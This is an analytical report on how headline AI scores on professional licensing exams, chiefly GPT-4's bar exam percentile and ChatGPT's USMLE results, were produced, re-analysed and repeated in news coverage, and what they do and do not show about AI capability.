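# How headline exam results shape regulators' and the public's estimates of AI capability

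## What professional exams test and how AI systems came to take them

People must pass a licensing exam, along with meeting other requirements, before they can practise a regulated profession such as law or medicine. Since late 2022, researchers and AI companies have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on questions from these exams and published the scores. Few people outside computer science can interpret a result on a technical benchmark, but nearly everyone has some idea of how hard it is to become a lawyer or a doctor.

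Exam scores influence capability estimates, which are people's and institutions' beliefs about how well an AI system would do a given task. A regulator needs such an estimate to decide whether a chatbot may give medical advice, and a patient needs one to decide whether to follow that advice. A pass can lead people to overestimate how ready a system is for practice. News that a developer overstated a pass can leave them unaware of how fast systems have improved since.

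### What the exams are for

The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) for lawyers is the US exam that features most often in AI headlines. The non-profit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) coordinates it, and states administer it. According to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, it is meant to test knowledge and skills that every lawyer should be able to show before getting a licence. Half of the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions, in which candidates apply legal principles to short sets of facts. Essays make up 30%, and two performance tasks make up 20%. In each task, candidates use a file of documents to produce a piece of legal work, such as a memo. State graders mark the written parts, and NCBE scales those marks to the multiple-choice results and computes a total out of 400. Each state sets its own passing mark. In 2018 these ranged from 260 in Alabama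 to 280 in Alaska, so the same performance could pass in one state and fail in another.

This version of the exam is being phased out. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people completed the first sitting of the replacement exam in July 2026. The new exam also tests skills such as client counselling and negotiation. The old exam will run for the last time in February 2028, according to NCBE's *NextGen Bar Exam Jurisdictions*. Every US bar score quoted below is from the old exam.

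Doctors in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three exams called Steps. According to the American Medical Association's *What is the USMLE®?*, Step 1 covers the basic sciences, Step 2 covers the clinical knowledge needed to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers the knowledge and decision-making needed to treat them independently. State medical boards use the results in their licensing decisions. The USMLE programme keeps its questions confidential, so outside researchers generally test AI systems on sample questions and practice material.

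Doctors, lawyers and accountants need more than an exam score to qualify. According to the USMLE website, a graduate of a foreign medical school has to pass the first two Steps, obtain a certificate, enter a US residency (several years of supervised hospital work), pass Step 3 and then apply to a state for a licence. The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, lists three routes to becoming a certified public accountant (CPA), all of which combine a degree, one or two years of work experience and the CPA exam. Aspiring lawyers normally need a law degree and also undergo a character check, for which NCBE carries out investigations.

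Much of the meaning of a pass comes from these other conditions. By the end of residency, supervisors have watched a candidate examine patients for years and know whether the candidate notices when something is wrong and asks for help in time. The exam can therefore focus on whether the candidate knows enough across the whole field, which supervisors see less clearly. Among people, wide knowledge also tends to come with abilities that no exam question tests, because hardly anyone learns the law of evidence without also learning to read a long document and follow a conversation. A language model that answers the same questions has met none of these conditions, and whether it also has those other abilities has to be tested separately. Kimberly Lomis, an AMA vice president, made a similar point in Lubell's *ChatGPT passed the USMLE. What does it mean for med ed?*, calling the exams just one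 metric of baseline medical knowledge.

### Terms for reading a score

A percentile rank is the share of a reference group of test-takers who scored below a given score, so the same score can rank differently in different groups. The bar exam is an example because states hold it twice a year, and the two sittings draw different candidates. NCBE (2026) estimates that about 76% of those who took the multiple-choice part in July 2026 were first-time takers. February sittings attract more people who have already failed, and pass rates are low. The ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026) reported rates of 41% in Illinois and 44% in Florida for February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the best-known AI exam claim, that its GPT-4 model scored at about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's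 Bar Exam Performance*, found that this score ranks near the 90th percentile among February candidates in Illinois but below the 69th among July candidates.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Barros, Moore and Barros-King, in *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, examined this by giving GPT-4 a set of bar questions and a first-year property law exam from their own law school. GPT-4 did fairly well on the bar questions and poorly on the law school exam. One exam question described a landowner who sold a plot and tried, in the deed, to reserve a right of way for a neighbour, which most US states do not allow. GPT-4 gave a general list of issues about rights of way and missed the rule. When the researchers named the rule in the question, GPT-4 explained it well but misapplied it and called the right of way valid.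 They attribute the gap between the two exams to cues in bar questions that point to the relevant law, whereas a lawyer has to spot the issue in the facts. They acknowledge that the study was small, and part of it is already out of date, because GPT-5 did well in preliminary tests in August 2025 on some of the tasks GPT-4 had failed.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score partly reflects memory, like that of a student who had seen the paper in advance. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam questions in training. For each exam, the company computed a second score without those questions and reported the lower of the two. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, argues that readers must assume the model had seen all earlier bar questions and their answers.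 It also says that OpenAI did not document whether it checked the bar exam, but the technical report describes that check. The broader concern about contamination is better founded, because such a check finds only the copies that its method can recognise.

Finally, calibration is the match between how likely someone thinks success is and how often it happens. Suppose a hospital manager looks at ten tasks and judges that an AI system has an 80% chance of doing each one properly. If the manager is well calibrated, about eight should succeed. If only five do, the estimates look 30 percentage points too high. Bad luck could also explain the result, but if the 80% estimates were right and the tasks were independent, five or fewer would succeed only about one time in thirty. If the manager had estimated 20% for each task and five succeeded, the estimates would look too low by the same margin.

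### From the first attempts to near-ceiling scores

The first bar exam result was a failure. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported 107 runs of GPT-3.5, the model generation behind the original ChatGPT, on practice multiple-choice questions. The model trailed human test-takers by about 17% on average, though the gap was small or negligible in evidence and torts.

The first widely reported AI pass on a professional exam was in medicine. In a study published in *PLOS Digital Health* early in 2023, ChatGPT scored about 60% on questions from all three Steps of the USMLE, roughly the level needed to pass. Lubell noted in an article for the AMA that some readers might conclude that AI could do what a doctor does, or that the exams were too simple.

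OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. According to its technical report, the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. OpenAI took questions from publicly available materials, wrote separate prompts for the multiple-choice and written parts, combined the marks using published scoring methods and estimated the percentile. The bar exam appeared in a table of more than thirty results, which varied widely. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and scored 2 out of 5 on a US high-school exam in English literature. The report's abstract mentioned only the bar exam result, though the same sentence began by calling GPT-4 "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

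*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a preprint by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues dated 15 March 2023, reported almost the same total. A preliminary version of the model scored 297 points across all three parts, above the passing mark in every state. The researchers' affiliations included two companies, one of them the legal AI firm Casetext. In a press release also titled *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Illinois Tech used the exam answers to support a claim about legal work, saying the result proved that a program could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

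Hundreds of similar tests followed. *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2024) covers 45 papers on national medical licensing exams alone, from 17 countries and regions, and excludes another 137 on exams in medical specialties. In the pooled multiple-choice results, GPT-4 scored 81% and GPT-3.5 scored 58%. GPT-4 passed in 26 of 29 cases. ChatGPT did significantly worse on open-ended questions than on multiple choice. More than half of the papers omitted the exact dates of their tests, which matters because OpenAI was updating the models during the period.

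Finance's main qualification, the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme, shows the pace of change well because its exams have three levels, rising from basic knowledge to case studies with written answers. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-3.5 failed the first two levels in 2023 while GPT-4 passed only the first, that newer models passed both in 2024, and that others later passed the third. They then tested old and new models on the same 980 mock questions, and all six newer models passed every level.

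### Scores at the end of 2026

The best models now score above 90% on multiple-choice questions from US professional exams in law and medicine and from the first two CFA levels. The table compares the latest results with those of GPT-4. The CFA rows use the better of two prompting methods for each model.

| Exam questions | GPT-4 | Latest top score | Source of latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bar, multiple-choice part | about 76% | 93.5% (ChatGPT 5.2) | Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) |
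| US medical licensing questions (MedQA-USMLE) | 86.1% | 94.7% | *From Small to Large* (2026) |
| CFA Level I | 80.9% | 97.6% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | Patel and colleagues |
| CFA Level II | 69.9% | 94.3% (GPT-5) | Patel and colleagues |
| CFA Level III, multiple choice | 65.9% | 86.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Patel and colleagues |
| CFA Level III, written answers | 58.1% | 92.0% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | Patel and colleagues |

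The bar figure deserves the most caution. It comes from a press release by Descrybe, a company whose own legal AI system scored 100% in the same comparison. The 200 questions came from a practice exam that NCBE sells, and the company concedes it cannot rule out contamination for any of the systems. The CFA written scores also call for caution, because another AI model graded the answers and may have favoured longer ones.

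Accounting has no comparable recent figure. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) says that models "have long passed" the profession's exams and cites a 2023 result in which GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across the CPA exam and three other certifications after seeing ten worked examples. Human candidates passed the CPA's financial accounting section about 40% of the time in 2024, according to AICPA figures.

In medicine, AI models also score highly on exams outside the United States. *JMed48k* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 55 Japanese licensing exams, covering several health professions and several years, and the model met the official pass mark in every one. In *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), all five proprietary models passed the Korean medical exam. Smaller models can also score highly. *From Small to Large* found that a model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, beat GPT-4's 2023 score on the US questions.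 But on PubMedQA, a test built on medical research abstracts, the best 2026 score was 81.6%, barely above GPT-4's 81.2%.

AI models also score further below full marks on written law exams outside the United States. In *GPBam* (2026), the best of 32 models scored 76 out of 100 on German public-law essays, and the third-best scored only 44. The top two models in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) scored 20 out of 30 on Thai bar essays, where 15 is the usual pass mark, and several others did about as well as the median student. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the past top scorers on Indian multiple-choice law exams, but all five lawyers who graded its written papers gave it a lower total than the human scripts. Results were more favourable in Taiwan, where five models met the admission threshold for the bar exam in *TW-LegalBench*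 (2026), though AI judges did the marking.

Scores like these raise three separate questions: whether the published figures were right, including the percentiles and the comparisons with human candidates; what the public, journalists and officials concluded from them; and what the systems can do at work. Evidence on the third question was scarce for years, and *APEX-Accounting* still reports few tests of real accounting work. But researchers have begun to measure directly how exam scores relate to performance at work. *LegalScope* (2026), for example, compares how models handle legal exam questions with how they handle real cases.

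## Re-analyses of the bar exam and medical exam claims

The two best-known exam claims, both from early 2023, are that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam and that ChatGPT passed the medical licensing exam. Other researchers later checked both claims. They gave the models the multiple-choice questions again, and the models did about as well as the original teams had reported, or better. The mistakes were in choosing which people to compare GPT-4 with and which ChatGPT answers to count.

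### How GPT-4 scored 297

OpenAI's score of 298 and the 297 that Katz, Bommarito and their co-authors reported come from the same test, so they are not independent findings. As Martínez (2024) points out, OpenAI thanked Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre for conducting its simulated bar exam, and the people who conducted it then wrote it up as *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. The one-point difference is in the multiple-choice half, where OpenAI reported 158 points and the paper reported 157.

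For that half, Katz and colleagues used a practice exam of 200 past questions. They ran GPT-4 through it 18 times, varying the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. GPT-4 averaged 75.7%, or 157 out of 200 on the exam's scale, compared with about 68% for human candidates. It did best in contracts (88%) and worst in civil procedure (61%), and it trailed the average student in torts and constitutional law.

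The written half used the six essay questions and two performance tasks from the July 2022 exam, but GPT-4 received them in a slightly different form from human candidates. The researchers had noticed that the models gave more detailed answers when given one part of a question at a time, so they split the questions up and lightly reworded the parts into full sentences.

Two of the paper's authors, a tenured law professor and a lawyer licensed in several jurisdictions, graded the answers together. They compared GPT-4's work with "representative good answers", which state bar authorities publish from real candidates, and debated each mark, aiming to be somewhat conservative. They also showed samples to peers, who rated the answers at least as highly. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tasks, where 4 is generally a pass. Its marks ranged from 5.0 on evidence to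 3.5 on civil procedure. Its mistakes included wrongly dividing the assets of an invalid trust.

Points are proportional to marks, so a mark of 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, gives 84 of the 120 points for essays and 56 of the 80 for performance tasks. Adding the 157 makes a total of 297.

Unlike this conversion, NCBE's scaling on the real exam makes the value of a 4.2 depend on how well the other candidates wrote. If they wrote well, it would be worth fewer than 140 points across the two written parts, and if they wrote poorly, more. Nobody can say which applies to GPT-4, because the same graders did not also mark a group of human candidates.

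### How 297 became the 90th percentile

NCBE does not release percentiles for the Uniform Bar Examination, and states generally publish only pass rates. People therefore turn to Illinois, which published percentile charts for its own, similar exam until it adopted the uniform one in July 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 290 is at the 85th percentile and 300 is at the 90th, so 297 falls just short of the 90th.

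Katz and colleagues mentioned this conversion only in a footnote in their March 2023 draft. OpenAI gave it far more prominence. It wrote in the first paragraph of its GPT-4 research page that the model scored "around the top 10% of test takers", and in the technical report it called its percentiles conservative. OpenAI documented how it had calculated most of the percentiles but gave no source for the bar exam figure.

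The February chart is a problem because many February candidates are repeating the exam. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score on the February 2019 chart was about 264, below the 266 that Illinois now requires to pass, while the median on the July chart was about 282. Ranking GPT-4 among February candidates therefore mostly compares it with people who have already failed once.

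### One score, several ranks

Martínez kept the score of 298 fixed and ranked it against three other groups. The table sets the results beside the February figures.

| Reference group | Where the distribution comes from | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | Illinois chart, 2019 | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | Illinois chart, 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
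| First-time candidates | Bell curve built from NCBE and New York data | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | The same curve, cut off at a pass mark | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July percentile is the easiest to calculate. The chart puts 290 at the 59th percentile and 300 at the 70th, so 298 falls at about the 68th. The preprint and the text of the published article give the same figure, while the published abstract gives "below the 69th". The estimate assumes that Illinois candidates resemble candidates elsewhere and that the state's old exam was similar enough to the uniform one. The February estimate makes the same assumptions, so the 22-point gap between them comes from the change of sitting.

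July candidates also include repeaters, about 23% nationally, who score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Nobody publishes the distribution of first-timers' scores, so Martínez constructed one. He assumed the scores follow a bell curve, which requires only an average and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). NCBE puts the first-timers' average at 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Because the exam's scaling gives the written half roughly the same average, he doubled this to get 287.6 for the whole exam.

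He worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York, using the formula

standard deviation = (pass mark − average) ÷ z

where z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the failing share of candidates lies. It is negative here because the pass mark is below the average. The percentiles he published imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the average, or 0.3 standard deviations, and about 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

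This estimate combines a national average with one state's pass rate, which is not ideal, but the result barely depends on the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 30 would put GPT-4 at the 64th percentile, and one of 40 would put it at the 60th. In the preprint, Martínez (2023) estimated the standard deviation from Illinois data instead and put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, and ranked the model among the rest. About 31% of the score distribution lies below 270 and 62% lies below GPT-4's score of 298. So 31 of the remaining 69 percentage points are below GPT-4, which puts it at about the 45th percentile. The published abstract gives the 48th, apparently because that is the rank for a round score of 300.

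The 15th percentile for written work is the least reliable of these numbers. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written half, which assumes that nobody could pass with less. But a candidate can make up for poor essays on the multiple-choice half. Martínez himself calls the assumption implausible, but argues that an underestimate on one half comes with a matching overestimate on the other. That doesn't correct the estimate for the essays alone. If scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.7, for instance, the same curves put GPT-4's written work at about the 20th percentile of those who pass overall.

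The cut-off also makes the rank sensitive to small changes in score. Martínez warns that nine fewer points on the essays would put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile of licensed lawyers. But his method excludes everyone who scored below 135, so a score of 131 would rank last no matter how many practising lawyers had once scored lower. If the grades were right, it is reasonable to conclude that GPT-4's written answers were below average for people who pass the bar, but the exact rank is not very reliable.

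Another reason to be wary of all these ranks, including the corrected ones, is that a rank well above the pass mark partly measures how much effort other candidates thought worthwhile. Martínez explained at a New York State Bar Association course that candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark (Alexander, 2024, *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*). He compared them to recruits who need to run a seven-minute mile for a military fitness test and have little reason to train for a faster one.

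### Checking the score itself

The analysis so far assumes that the score of 298 is correct. Martínez also tested that assumption, and he closely reproduced the result for the multiple-choice half. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% over 50 runs of the same kind of practice exam, compared with 75.7% originally. Changing the temperature made no significant difference.

The prompt did affect GPT-4's accuracy, which fell to 70.9% when Martínez wrote only "Please answer the following question" and rose to 79.5% when he first gave it several sample questions with explained answers. Among July candidates, those results would rank at the 70th and 95th percentiles on the multiple-choice half. The choice of prompt, which headlines don't mention, can thus move a rank by 25 percentile points, more than the difference between the February and July groups.

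He could not check the written half in the same way, because its score depends on human judgment, so he compared the grading with official practice. Official graders receive training and detailed guidelines for each question. Before they start, they mark 30 sample essays without knowing who wrote them and compare results until they agree. Katz and colleagues reported no rubric and no training in bar exam grading, and their two graders did not work blind at first, although the peers who checked samples did.

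The representative answers were also an unreliable standard for grading. Maryland's bar examiners, who supplied them, describe them as neither average nor necessarily perfect and do not say what marks they received, so it is hard to know whether an answer of similar quality deserves a 4 or a 5. Martínez was also suspicious of the grades because GPT-4 ranked no higher than GPT-3.5 on three other exams that involve writing, including two US high-school exams in English. These problems do not prove that the grades were too generous, but they make the written score, and any percentile that includes it, much less certain than the multiple-choice score.

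GPT-4 passed by a comfortable margin. It would have to lose 28 of its 140 written points to fall from 298 to the usual pass mark of 270, which means an average grade below 3.4 instead of 4.2. Martínez agrees that the essay grades would need to be wildly wrong for GPT-4 to have failed.

### The original researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, when students were probably better prepared. But they agreed with Martínez that the lack of official score distributions complicates any conversion of scores to percentiles.

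Neither reason answers the main objection, that February candidates are the wrong group. The July 2018 chart also predates the pandemic, and it still puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile. GPT-4 would need about 320 points to reach the 90th percentile on that chart. For the essays to make up the difference, its written grades would have to average about 4.9 instead of 4.2. That is conceivable, since it scored 5.0 on one essay, but the claim would then be about a different score from the published one.

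Katz and Bommarito also promised to clear up "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. That version appeared in April 2024, and its abstract compares the 297 points with the pass marks but does not mention a percentile.

### How ChatGPT came to pass the medical exam

The medical claim had a different problem. It rested largely on *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023), published in *PLOS Digital Health*. The study used sample questions that the USMLE programme had made public in June 2022. One advantage of these questions was that ChatGPT's training data ended earlier, so the model could not have memorised the answers. After removing questions with images, the researchers presented the rest in three formats: without answer options, as ordinary multiple choice, and as multiple choice with a request to explain each option.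 Physicians then judged every response accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate.

Kung and colleagues published two percentages for each result, one that excluded indeterminate responses and one that included them. The two could differ widely. For the 119 Step 1 questions in the ordinary multiple-choice format, the percentages imply that ChatGPT got 43 right, got 34 wrong and gave indeterminate responses to 42. The 43 correct answers are 55.8% of the 77 clear answers and 36.1% of all 119 questions.

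The study tested three question formats on each of three Steps, which gives nine combinations. Six of the nine results are above 60%, roughly the level needed to pass, if indeterminate responses are excluded. If every question is counted, only one result is above 60%, and it comes from the format without answer options, which the real exam does not use.

The strongest criticism came from Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) at the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), a US body that examines doctors. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, they pointed out that the real exam scores an unanswered question as wrong. By that rule, ChatGPT's multiple-choice scores in the study were 36.1% on Step 1, 56.9% on Step 2 and 54.9% on Step 3 (55.7% in the study's journal version), all below the approximate pass mark. They quote the study as placing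 ChatGPT "comfortably within the passing range". In the journal version, ChatGPT only approaches that range, which is still hard to reconcile with 36.1% on Step 1.

Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) used the same public questions in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* and reported 64.4% on Step 1 and 57.8% on Step 2. Both teams tested ChatGPT within a few weeks of its release and excluded questions with images, yet their Step 1 scores differ by 28 percentage points when every question is counted.

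Gilson and colleagues concluded, on thin evidence, that ChatGPT had achieved the equivalent of a passing score for a third-year medical student. The model exceeded 60% on only one of their four question sets. That set had 87 questions, few enough that chance alone could shift the score by about ten points either way. On the two sets from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank that medical students use to prepare for exams, ChatGPT scored 44% and 42%. Its AMBOSS Step 1 score put it at the 30th percentile of the question bank's users.

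### What the examiners found when they ran the test

Yaneva and colleagues then ran the test themselves, in February and March 2023. They gave ChatGPT all 377 public sample questions, including those with images, although the model could read only the text. They asked each question three times, each in a new session, and marked an answer correct only if ChatGPT named the correct option and no other. The percentages below cover all 377 questions.

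| Exam | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 60.8% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Step 2 | 70.8% | 67.5% | 71.7% |
| Step 3 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 63.5% |

Seven of the nine results are above 60%. The article's text mentions only one Step 3 run below that level, but its figures show two. On questions without images, ChatGPT did better than in either earlier study. Kung and colleagues had claimed more than their data supported, but the examiners, who had no obvious reason to favor the model, ran a stricter test and got results closer to Kung and colleagues' claim than to their scores.

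No AI system in any of these studies passed the USMLE, because none took the actual exam. The 60% mark is only a rule of thumb, since candidates get different versions of the exam and the examiners adjust scores statistically for differences in difficulty. The sample sets are less than half as long as the real exams, and the examiners control their difficulty less strictly. Yaneva and colleagues judged ChatGPT's results on the Step 1 and Step 2 samples consistent with passing, because those samples were about as hard as the real exams.

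They reached a different conclusion about Step 3, whose sample questions were noticeably easier than those on the real exam. They estimated that at least two of the three runs would have scored below 60% on a real version. The real Step 3 also includes computer simulations of patient cases, which ChatGPT did not attempt.

A pass would also have been a weaker achievement than it sounds. First-time candidates from accredited US medical schools score on average about two standard deviations above the pass mark. If their scores follow a bell curve, someone exactly at the pass mark would outrank only about 2% of them. Unlike the bar exam headline, which exaggerated GPT-4's rank, the medical headlines gave no rank, so readers could easily assume that a system that passes is about as good as a typical young doctor.

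Many other "USMLE" scores are even further from the real exam because they come from MedQA, a dataset whose questions mostly originate from test-preparation websites. Yaneva and colleagues note that these questions may be easier or harder than real ones, so a MedQA score cannot show whether a system would pass. This is also true of the 94.7% a model scored on MedQA in 2026, although a score that high makes failing much less likely.

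### Why the total hides so much

Across repeated runs, ChatGPT answered 76 of the 377 questions (20%) correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Its total score moved by only a few points, because the questions it newly got right roughly cancelled out those it newly got wrong. This inconsistency matters more to a patient or doctor than to an exam candidate, because they usually ask a question once and could get either a correct or an incorrect answer. Yaneva and colleagues add that ChatGPT sounded equally confident in both cases.

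ChatGPT's scores also varied widely by subject. It scored 32% on questions about statistics, epidemiology, research ethics and regulation, and 67% on everything else. The first group had only 25 questions, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. When a question referred to a graph that ChatGPT could not see, it sometimes described an imaginary one in detail. It still answered these questions correctly far more often than it would have by guessing, perhaps because some of them can be answered without the image.

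Unlike outside researchers, the examiners had data on each question's item difficulty, meaning the share of real candidates who had answered it correctly. They compared this with whether ChatGPT answered the question correctly. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, the correlations averaged 0.22 for Step 1, 0.23 for Step 2 and 0.03 for Step 3. ChatGPT was therefore only slightly more likely to answer a question correctly if people found it easy, and there was almost no such difference on Step 3.

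ChatGPT did worse on harder AMBOSS questions in both a larger and a smaller study, and the pattern was stronger for Step 1 than for Step 2. *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* found a correlation of −0.285 between a question's rated difficulty and ChatGPT's performance on Step 2 material. In the Step 1 set that Gilson and colleagues used, ChatGPT answered 9 of the 14 easiest questions correctly and none of the 9 hardest.

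A single person's answers would not track item difficulty closely either, since everyone misses some easy questions and gets some hard ones right. If candidates answer 75% of questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across questions, a typical candidate's answers would have a correlation of only about 0.35 with item difficulty. Yaneva and colleagues do not report this correlation for individual people, so the results for Steps 1 and 2 are weak evidence that different questions are hard for ChatGPT than for people, though the Step 3 result is more striking.

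### What survived

GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile rank on the bar exam does not hold for test-takers in general, and still less for lawyers. Its passing result stands, subject to the doubts about the essay grades. The results also still show rapid progress between model generations. Among July candidates, GPT-3.5's score of 213 ranked at about the 1st percentile, lower than the 10th that OpenAI had reported, while GPT-4 ranked at the 68th.

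The medical claim still holds in part, since ChatGPT could probably have reached the pass mark on the multiple-choice questions of Steps 1 and 2. The claim for all three exams was premature, but only briefly. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* tested both models on three sittings of the German medical licensing exam, where students averaged 76%. GPT-3.5 scored 58% and passed one sitting, while GPT-4 scored 85% and passed all three.

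Corrections came out more slowly than new models. Yaneva and colleagues published their analysis of GPT-3.5 in November 2023, almost eight months after OpenAI released GPT-4. A reader who learned that month that ChatGPT's pass on the medical exam had been doubtful would have learned something true about an outdated model.

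## How the claims moved through news coverage and official documents

Martínez posted his re-analysis of the bar exam score in June 2023, three months after OpenAI's announcement, and the medical examiners published theirs that November. By then a university, news organisations, the bar examiners' magazine and the UK government had each repeated one of the original claims. Some writers dropped a condition or attached a figure to the wrong part of the exam, while others were more cautious than the original announcements.

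### The bar exam claim

Casetext helped produce the bar exam result and stood to gain from it. Two of the paper's four authors, Pablo Arredondo and Shang Gao, worked for the company. According to LawNext (2023), a legal technology news site, Casetext launched CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers built on GPT-4, on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released the model. Lawyers could use CoCounsel to review contracts, draft research memos and prepare for depositions. A high score for GPT-4 on the bar exam was good publicity for a product already on sale. Casetext's interest matters mainly for the written half of the exam, because two of the paper's authors graded it themselves.

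The first news reports came out before the paper did. The legal news sites LawNext and Above the Law both worked from a Casetext announcement that described the paper as forthcoming, so their readers could not check how the researchers had run the test. Casetext said that GPT-4 had passed every part of the exam and beaten the average human test-taker. That fairly modest claim has held up, since GPT-4's score is above average among both July candidates and first-time candidates. But LawNext's headline already placed the model in the top 10%, and Casetext added that the implications "go far beyond passing the bar exam".

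Four more accounts of the result followed. Illinois Tech, where Katz teaches, issued a press release. Reuters ran a story by Sloan, Casetext wrote its own account for the legal site JD Supra, and Oranje (2023) discussed the result in *The Bar Examiner*, NCBE's magazine.

| Version | Claim about the score | Source given | Casetext's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Tech, 15 March 2023 | "75 percent on the bar exam", enough for the 90th percentile | The new paper | Names Casetext as a collaborator, omits its product |
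| Sloan, same day | 297 points, the 90th percentile of "actual test takers" | The paper and an interview with Katz | Identifies two Casetext employees, omits the product |
| Casetext | 298 points, the 90th percentile on both halves of the exam | The paper | Discloses both the employees and the product |
| Oranje, summer 2023 | 90th percentile on the multiple-choice half | OpenAI's announcement, with a note citing Martínez | Not mentioned |

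Illinois Tech's press release wrongly linked GPT-4's result on the multiple-choice questions, about 75% correct, with the 90th percentile, which was the rank of its total score on the whole exam. A reader would naturally conclude that 75% correct puts a candidate in the top tenth. The total score of 297 appears further down the page, but only beside the states' pass marks.

Oranje, who runs NCBE's assessment programmes, applied the 90th-percentile figure to the Multistate Bar Examination, the multiple-choice half of the exam. This made the figure more accurate, because GPT-4 ranks at the 86th percentile among July candidates on multiple choice, but at the 68th on the exam as a whole. Oranje also expressed disappointment that a system with access to so much legal expertise had not achieved a perfect score.

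Sloan stayed closest to the paper and so repeated its mistake. "Actual test takers" sounds like everyone who sits the exam, but the rank came from a February sitting with many repeat candidates. A reporter could have caught this only by knowing how much the two sittings differ. The story's opening claim, that AI can outperform most law school graduates on the exam, still holds under the re-analysis, which puts GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. When Sloan asked NCBE for comment, it replied that lawyers have skills from education and experience that "AI cannot currently match", but Sloan reported no objection from NCBE to the percentile.

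Casetext was the most open about its commercial interest, but it reported the score least accurately, claiming that GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile on the written half as well as on multiple choice. GPT-4's written work ranks only at the 69th percentile even among February candidates, the comparison most favorable to it.

Casetext also wrote that GPT-4 had passed with an accuracy of 74.5%, 9.5% higher than the human average of 68%. The 74.5% appears to be GPT-4's 298 points divided by the maximum of 400, while the 68% is the share of multiple-choice questions that people answer correctly, so the two figures are on different scales. Martínez puts the average total for first-time candidates at 287.6 points, or about 72% of the maximum. GPT-4's total is less than 4% higher than that average.

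The company told readers that passing the bar is only one requirement for practising law and that neither GPT-4 nor CoCounsel can replace lawyers, but it moved quickly from the exam to the product. Gao said that GPT-4's abilities were already saving lawyers time across CoCounsel's functions, though the article gives no measurements. The company ended its case by suggesting that lawyers who had thought it irresponsible to trust such a product would soon think it irresponsible not to.

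According to Casetext, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert* picked up the result. Sean Silverman, a bar exam tutor, told Sloan that the exam attracted so much attention because people know it is hard, and that they might be less impressed by a pass on a test for high-schoolers. OpenAI had published weaker results on other writing tests at the same time. Martínez cites a rank of about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. Someone who saw only the bar exam result would have had little reason to suspect that writing might be GPT-4's weak point.

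### The medical exam claim

The medical claim was more cautious at the start. A December 2022 preprint by Kung and colleagues put ChatGPT "at or near the passing threshold" for all three exams. MedPage Today's *AI Passes U.S. Medical Licensing Exam* (2023) quotes that phrase mid-article, but its headline and first sentence report a pass. Medscape, another news site for doctors, also announced a pass in its headline and added that ChatGPT had done so without cramming.

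MedPage Today reported a second passing result on the same day, from Google's Flan-PaLM model, which had scored 67.6% on what the article calls USMLE questions. That figure comes from MedQA's practice questions, so it cannot show whether the model would pass the real exam. The article also leaves out that the researchers testing ChatGPT had removed questions with images, and that ChatGPT's higher percentages excluded every response the graders had classed as indeterminate.

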